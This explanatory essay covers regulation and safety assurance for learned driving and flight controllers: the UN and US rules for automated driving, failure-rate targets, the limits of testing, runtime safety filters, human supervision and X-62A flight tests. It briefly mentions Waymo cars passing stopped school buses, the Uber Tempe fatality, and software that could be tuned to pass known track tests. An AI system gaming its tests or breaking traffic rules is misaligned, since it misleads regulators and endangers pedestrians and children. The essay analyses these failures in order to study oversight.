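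It makes a similar objection to the duty on traffic rules, which it supports as a design aim but not as a federal standard. American traffic laws differ between states and towns, and drivers often have to use judgment in applying them. This is a serious problem for a car sold nationwide, but less so for a robotaxi that serves a few mapped cities. Texas's rule on stopped school buses also leaves a driver very little to judge.

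According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle must enter a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. In another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE points out that manufacturers must report a failure to reach this condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the rules don't define. On that reading, a car that stopped on a railway crossing would have met the requirement, and the manufacturer wouldn't have to report it as a failure to reach the condition.

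Even the duties without exceptions aren't guarantees. "Shall comply" makes the manufacturer responsible for the car's compliance, but the evidence that the car will comply still consists mostly of a limited number of tests.

### Why the drafters avoided a fixed driving test

In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The EU made a similar choice in its earlier rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex. Lawmakers thought these systems were so complex that tests had to be supplemented with documents showing the absence of unreasonable risk.

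The argument is sound but incomplete. A track test covers a few of the situations a car will meet, and a company that knows which ones can tune its software to pass. Extensive simulation did not rule out collisions for the aircraft networks either. With a safety case, the manufacturer must at least explain why its tests are representative. The rules also have to work for buses, delivery vans and robotaxis, and in countries with very different legal systems.

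Manufacturers and consumer advocates both object to the lack of measurable criteria, for different reasons. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries that testing could continue indefinitely, because the regulation does not define when validation is "sufficient". It also considers some process rules too detailed, such as those on the qualifications of individual simulation staff. Most importantly, it argues that regulating a company's procedures does not establish a minimum level of safety, since the result depends on the judgment of the people involved.

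Consumer Reports fears that manufacturers will end up approving themselves. In Europe, an authority has to approve a vehicle before sale, but US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a safety case without independent review could become a formality there. The organisation also wants companies to report the miles driven, because a crash rate can't be calculated from the number of crashes alone.

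The guidance so far does little to answer these objections. One proposal covers tests of how people respond when a car asks them to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the revision removed references to user numbers and statistical methods. Another proposal would encourage manufacturers to explain their sample size, but would not set a minimum. The guidance is also not binding. A proposed introduction, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for assessors to judge each safety case on its own merits.

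The quality of the assessor is therefore decisive. Under the 1958 agreement, if one lenient authority accepts a weak safety case, the driving system can be sold in the other countries too. The drafting group has listed the mutual recognition provisions for review and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, plans at least two rounds of amendments.

### One school bus under four sets of rules

Stopping for a school bus is a useful test of these rules because the required behaviour is clear. If the UN rules applied in Texas, the manufacturer would have to show that its car obeys state law, so its safety case should include a claim that the car stays stopped until the bus's signals are off. Evidence could include simulations of buses seen from side streets and in low sun, track tests with a real stop arm, and records of encounters on public roads.

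The manufacturer would also have to show that no other aim overrides this one. Waymo traced its fault to a conflict between waiting for a school bus and clearing the way for priority vehicles, and Consumer Reports says the draft itself requires an appropriate reaction to priority vehicles. An assessor who asked how the software ranks the two duties might have found the problem, but the rules don't guarantee that anyone would ask. The rules also leave remote assistance for later work, although a remote assistant's mistaken answer released one of the Waymo cars.

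NHTSA is planning a more measurable approach. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and develop tests for them. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. The agency plans to ask for public comments first and to finish before President Trump's term ends.

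A school-bus competency test might require 30 successful stops on a track, with the bus in different positions. A car that failed to stop one time in ten would have a 96% chance of failing the test, while a car that failed to stop one time in 5,000 would pass more than 99% of the time. Such a test would catch gross faults and be easy to repeat after every update, but it could not show that violations are rare.

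Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. British courts already judge careless driving against the standard of a competent and careful driver, but they apply it to individual acts rather than to a fleet. The Act also requires a vehicle to be capable of travelling legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. This definition allows for the possibility of violations, unlike the UN duty to comply.

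If Britain had Texas's school-bus rule, the natural evidence would be a fleet's violation rate per encounter with a stopped bus. That rate should be compared with the rate for careful drivers, who hardly ever pass a stopped bus, so a fleet could not justify its violations by pointing to the many people who also drive past.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, does not cover ordinary road vehicles, but it would cover something like a driverless transporter in a factory yard, with a learned camera system that stops it whenever a bus extends its stop arm. If a safety component relies on machine learning and has "self-evolving" behaviour, an independent body has to assess it before sale. A manufacturer might avoid this assessment by arguing that a network does not evolve if its weights no longer change after training.

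The regulation also says that the control system of a machine with such behaviour must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. This ban is close to the ones that engineers can prove a machine will obey. A manufacturer could enforce the transporter's space limit with a conventional device that cuts the power at a boundary, whatever the network outputs. That would keep the transporter out of an area reserved for buses, but stopping for a bus elsewhere in the yard would still depend on the camera system recognising the stop arm.

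## From guarantee to risk estimate and level of oversight

Anyone who approves a learned controller has to turn proofs, filters and trial results into a judgment about how often the machine will hurt someone. Harm can occur while all the assumptions behind a guarantee hold, or after one of them has failed. If A means that they all hold during an hour of operation, then

P(harm) = P(A) × P(harm | A) + P(not A) × P(harm | not A)

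where the vertical bar means "given". A perfect proof makes P(harm | A) zero, provided the proved property rules out the harm in question. (A proof that an arm never strikes anyone too hard doesn't cover a part that it drops on someone's foot.) It leaves the other product unchanged.

Suppose a robot arm has a filter that has been proved correct, but one of the proof's assumptions fails on average once every 100,000 hours, for instance because the cameras lose sight of a hand. If one in ten of these failures injures someone, the risk of injury is one in a million per hour. A thousand of these arms, each working 2,000 hours a year, would injure about two people a year even though the proof is correct.

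The least reliable assumption usually accounts for most of the estimated risk. If the assumption about the sensors fails once in 1,000 hours, and those about the dynamics, the people nearby and the software each fail once in a million hours, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the sensors, and a better model of the arm's motion would make almost no difference.

Assumptions also fail more often than people get hurt, so engineers can measure the assumptions' failure rate sooner. By the rule of three, engineers need three million hours without an injury to show directly that the arm injures at most one person per million hours. They need only 300,000 hours without a failed assumption to show that assumptions fail at most once in 100,000 hours. They then need other evidence, such as staged failures with a dummy, for the figure of one injury in ten failures.

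The proof itself can also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that one could in principle assign a probability to this, but that the number would be hard to justify. If the proof is faulty, we learn nothing from it about the true failure rate, which could be very low or very high.

### Failure targets for aircraft, cars and robots

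Safety standards set targets for how rarely equipment may fail, but they count different things.

| Field | Target per hour | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Below 1 in a billion | Catastrophic failure conditions, excluding software faults |
| Cars, strictest level of ISO 26262 | Below 1 in 100 million | Random hardware faults that defeat a safety goal |
| Robots, performance level d of ISO 13849 | From 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Dangerous failures of a safety function, such as a protective stop |

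Littlewood and Strigini call the airliner target the most frequently quoted. They calculate that it still gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for robots unless a risk assessment justified a different level.

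The arm in the example injures people 1,000 times as often as the airliner target would allow catastrophic failures. Comparing its injury rate directly with the limit for robots is misleading, even though the two figures match, because that limit applies to failures of the protective stop. A failed stop injures someone only if a person needs it before anyone notices the fault, so injuries are normally much rarer than failures.

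None of the three figures covers a network that makes a bad decision on working hardware. The standards deal with design errors mainly through rules for how engineers develop and check a product. A reported hardware failure rate of one in 100 million per hour therefore doesn't measure how often the policy will steer the wrong way.

### Why testing can't show the strictest targets

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long engineers would have to test a program that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the program would run for about ten billion hours between failures. With one copy running, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear on average. With 10,000 copies running day and night, it would take 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a reliable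 estimate. The airliner target in the table is ten times looser, which would reduce the wait with 10,000 copies to about 11 years.

Developers repair the faults they find during testing. Statistical models called reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable the repaired program is. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. To meet their requirement, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, reaching that rate would take 23 repairs, and finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years. Each further improvement takes longer because testers find the common faults first.

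Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by asking what a tester should believe after a long run without failures. If the tester starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of lasting another billion. A tester can justify higher probabilities only by having good reasons to trust the program before the test begins.

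Redundancy doesn't solve the problem, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two policies trained on similar recordings would presumably share many weaknesses too. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly show ultra-high reliability.

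For the strictest targets, developers therefore need evidence from the design, such as simplicity, well-understood physics and proofs. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no example in 1993. A filter that checks a stopping distance fits that description much better than a network with billions of weights.

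### Dividing the system into parts that can be tested

Runtime assurance is an architecture that puts such a filter around a less trusted controller. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes filters that can hand control back at any moment from latched filters, which keep the backup in charge until a stated condition is met. Latching prevents control from jumping back and forth between the two controllers.

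This architecture makes testing easier, besides allowing a proof that doesn't depend on the policy. Suppose the policy needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours and the filter fails in one rescue out of 1,000. Together they fail once in a million hours. Showing that directly would take three million hours of driving without a failure. But engineers can show the policy's rate with a few thousand hours of driving, and the filter's rate with 3,000 successful rescues staged on a track. At two minutes each, those rescues take 100 hours.

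The multiplication is valid only if the staged rescues resemble real ones. If the policy mostly needs rescuing on ice, where the filter also overestimates how well the brakes work, the filter may fail in one real rescue out of ten. The combined system would then fail once in 10,000 hours instead of once in a million.

### Oversight that fits the guarantee

An operator who relies on a proof or a filter has to check that its assumptions still hold. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes ModelPlex, a method that turns the model used in a proof into a check that runs during operation. The check compares measured motion with what the model permits and switches to a fallback when they don't match. Suppose the proof assumes that a car brakes at 5 m/s² or more, but full braking slows it by only 0.3 m/s in a tenth of a second, which is 3 m/s². The assumption is false, but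 the check has detected this only during an emergency. It would be better to measure the grip beforehand, and the fallback should not depend on the missing grip.

The operator also has to control changes to the system, and which changes matter depends on the proof. Retraining invalidates a proof about a particular network, such as the proofs for aircraft collision avoidance. The proof for the robot arm's filter makes no assumption about the policy, so it still holds after retraining, but a heavier gripper, worn brakes or a new camera could invalidate it.

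A company that relies on a statistical bound needs to count violations in service and have a written rule for when to stop. Suppose it claims that its cars break a certain rule in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, and it agrees to suspend service after the fourth violation in any batch of 10,000. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, a given batch has a 2% chance of triggering a suspension. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is 99%, and the fourth violation comes after about 4,000 encounters on average. For severe harm, the company might have to stop after the first event. It should choose the number of violations before release, because afterwards it will always be able to find a reason to wait for another one.

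This kind of oversight accepts that some violations will happen before anyone acts. It suits frequent, minor events better than rare, deadly ones.

When a policy has no useful guarantee, as is the case for most general-purpose robot policies, the operator needs either a person who can intervene in time or a way to confine the robot. A fence with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate works however badly the policy behaves, and it doesn't require anyone to react quickly. But a fenced-off robot can't do the jobs people want robots to do in their homes.

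### How well people supervise machines

A human supervisor has to notice a problem, decide what to do and act before harm becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe: someone gives it in the wrong situation, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. A person taking over can act unsafely in any of these ways. Waymo's remote assistant, whose wrong answer sent a waiting car past a school bus, gave a command in the wrong situation.

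The time people take to resume control of an automated car varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked people in a driving simulator to take back control at about 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in 2 seconds and about 800 metres in 26. People hurry more in an emergency, but they also have to choose the right manoeuvre.

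Attention is a bigger problem than reaction time, as a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed. An Uber test car with a safety driver killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact without predicting that she would cross the car's path. The driver was looking at a phone. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one and had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving.

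The more reliable a machine is, the harder it is to supervise. If a policy makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, someone who watches it for 2,000 hours a year will see one about every five years. That person gets almost no practice, and the employer can't tell from the record whether they would react in time. The employer can stage errors to give the person practice and measure their reactions. Until it has done this, it has little basis for dividing its risk estimate by ten because a person is watching.

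Another problem is that remote staff see only what the cameras capture and the connection transmits. They can help a stationary car that can safely wait, but if a car needs help within a second, the safeguard has to be on board.

### The X-62A: learned pilots in a restricted aircraft

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, shows how several kinds of oversight can support a policy that has no guarantee. In 2023, learned policies flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), a statement by DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the project. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, confirms in *Autonomy for the World* that its developers used reinforcement learning.

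The policies had learned from billions of simulated manoeuvres, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports. The simulations at first contained no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before the real flights. None of this proved what the policies would do in the air. The protection came from the aircraft and the people in it:

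- The experimental controller could use only part of the range of speeds and manoeuvres that an F-16 can fly, which left room for a recovery.
- "Safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits. The Air Current explains that when the aircraft approaches a limit, they switch off the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and give control to a human pilot.
- Safety pilots on board could disconnect the policy independently.

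The trips date from the late 1990s, so they had a long record of their own and did not depend on the policy. They also handled the tasks for which a human might be too slow. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a collision would have been just over a second away on a direct course. (The magazine gives the speed as Mach 2.) A pilot can't wait until then to judge whether the policy is making a mistake, so the crew needs rules about distance and approach that let it spot a problem earlier.

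Hobbs and colleagues' Air Force Research Laboratory plan for a related test also restricted the surroundings. A learned policy would join a second aircraft in formation only by day, in clear weather, within fixed altitudes and with no other traffic nearby. It would first practise with a simulated partner. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its area, with the trips as a backup and a safety pilot ready to intervene if both failed.

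According to Kohler, the pilots did not have to use their safety switch during the 2023 dogfights, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports the same for the flights leading up to them. The test school's commandant told The Debrief that the policies never broke the training rules, and that the aircraft's safety features had allowed the team to take "elevated technical risk". This record is weak statistical evidence of safety. If 21 flights all pass without an intervention, the 95% upper bound on the chance of needing one is still 13% per flight. That bound also assumes that the system stayed the same, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights.

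The pilots never had to intervene, so the record also can't show how well they would have done so. The decision to fly was still reasonable, because it relied on the trips, the restrictions and the crew rather than on the policies behaving well.

### A false assumption that did no harm

In September 2024, a filter called Guardrails flew on the same aircraft, this time supervising a human pilot. It mixes the pilot's commands with those of a prepared turn and gives the turn more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test scenarios over five flights, in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. The filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test and outside a forbidden area in others.

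The aircraft exceeded its acceleration limit by a fraction of a g, although the filter never commanded more than 4 g, four times normal gravity. In the model, the aircraft's acceleration approaches the command without passing it. The real aircraft overshot because its control system is more complicated. Singletary and colleagues nevertheless report a 100% success rate. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops such safety technology.

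In terms of the risk formula, the assumption was false whenever the pilot pulled hard, but the chance of harm given that failure was close to zero, because an F-16 can withstand about 9 g. If the wings had broken at 4 g, the same small error would have been fatal. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the commanded limit or using a better model. They kept the model simple to make the design easier, which was sensible for an aircraft with so much strength in reserve.

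*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter with a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. More recent flights have given learned policies harder tasks. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a real aircraft in eight flights, using live sensor data. In a parallel programme in April 2026, engineers tested rules to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by the user, according to U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that a human safety pilot still joins every test flight. This precaution is appropriate because a few dozen successful intercepts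 add little to what anyone can guarantee about the policies.

### Can anyone prove that a system is safe in the world?

Some researchers want guarantees strong enough to replace much of this supervision, including for far more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, within the world model, the system meets the specification or the probability of breaking it is below a stated limit. The spacecraft docking result has the same structure on a tiny scale, with equations of motion as the world model, a speed limit as the specification and a program that checks the certificate as the verifier.

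The limits of testing support their case. If testing cannot show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a developer who claims this needs another basis. And if the first failure could be a catastrophe, it is too late to measure the failure rate by counting failures in service.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that strong proofs about the physical world are out of reach. Proofs apply to symbols, and at best they will cover rough approximations of the world over short periods. Many of the dangers people worry about involve processes, such as the effect of a new molecule on the human body, that nobody can model or measure in enough detail. Physical systems also change, so someone would have to keep inspecting them to check that a proof still applied.

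Littlewood and Strigini already pointed out the gap between model and product in 1993. Mitsch adds that proofs with reachable sets cover only a few seconds, so they establish little about a flight of several hours.

Supporters can reply that a useful proof doesn't need an exact model, only one whose errors stay within known bounds. Nobody can predict where a person's hand will be in a quarter of a second, but the robot arm's filter needs only a limit on how fast the hand can move. Engineers design bridges in a similar way, calculating with simplified loads and then adding a margin. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for software, where a tiny change in the input can cause a completely different output and there may be no measurable "stress" to add a margin to. Their objection is strong against a proof about a large network but weaker against a filter that limits distance, speed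 or energy, where margins make sense.

It is harder to estimate how likely the world model is to leave out something important. Dalrymple and colleagues allow world models that express uncertainty, such as by including competing hypotheses. The proof then covers known doubts, such as whether a road is slippery. But no calculation inside the model can give the probability of a cause that nobody put into it. That probability is part of P(not A), and people have to estimate it from experience, inspections and past surprises.

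So Dickson's argument leaves room for useful guarantees for an arm beside a workbench, where a few measurable limits cover most of what can go wrong. The argument is much stronger for a general-purpose robot in a kitchen, where developers lack both a reliable world model and a specification of harm. A proof that gave a probability of one in a billion would look far more precise than the knowledge behind it.

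### Why one average is not enough

Even a correct estimate of total risk can be a poor basis for a decision. Koopman, whose standard for robotaxis applies to every specific situation, also objects that an average can hide who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and a robotaxi fleet driving the same miles would kill 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would double, and the pedestrians never chose to ride in the cars.

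Rejecting the fleet would mean 40 more deaths in total, which is a serious argument for accepting it if the only alternative is human drivers. But if the developer could slow the cars near crossings, the average would not justify leaving a known danger in place.

An assessor can account for Koopman's objection by applying the risk formula separately to pedestrians, passengers, school buses and other important cases. But each case then needs its own evidence, and a fleet that meets thousands of school buses a week may meet only a few wheelchair users crossing at night. Gathering enough evidence by counting could take decades for a case that rare, so the developer would have to rely on a filter whose assumptions have been tested, lower the speed or keep the cars away from such situations.
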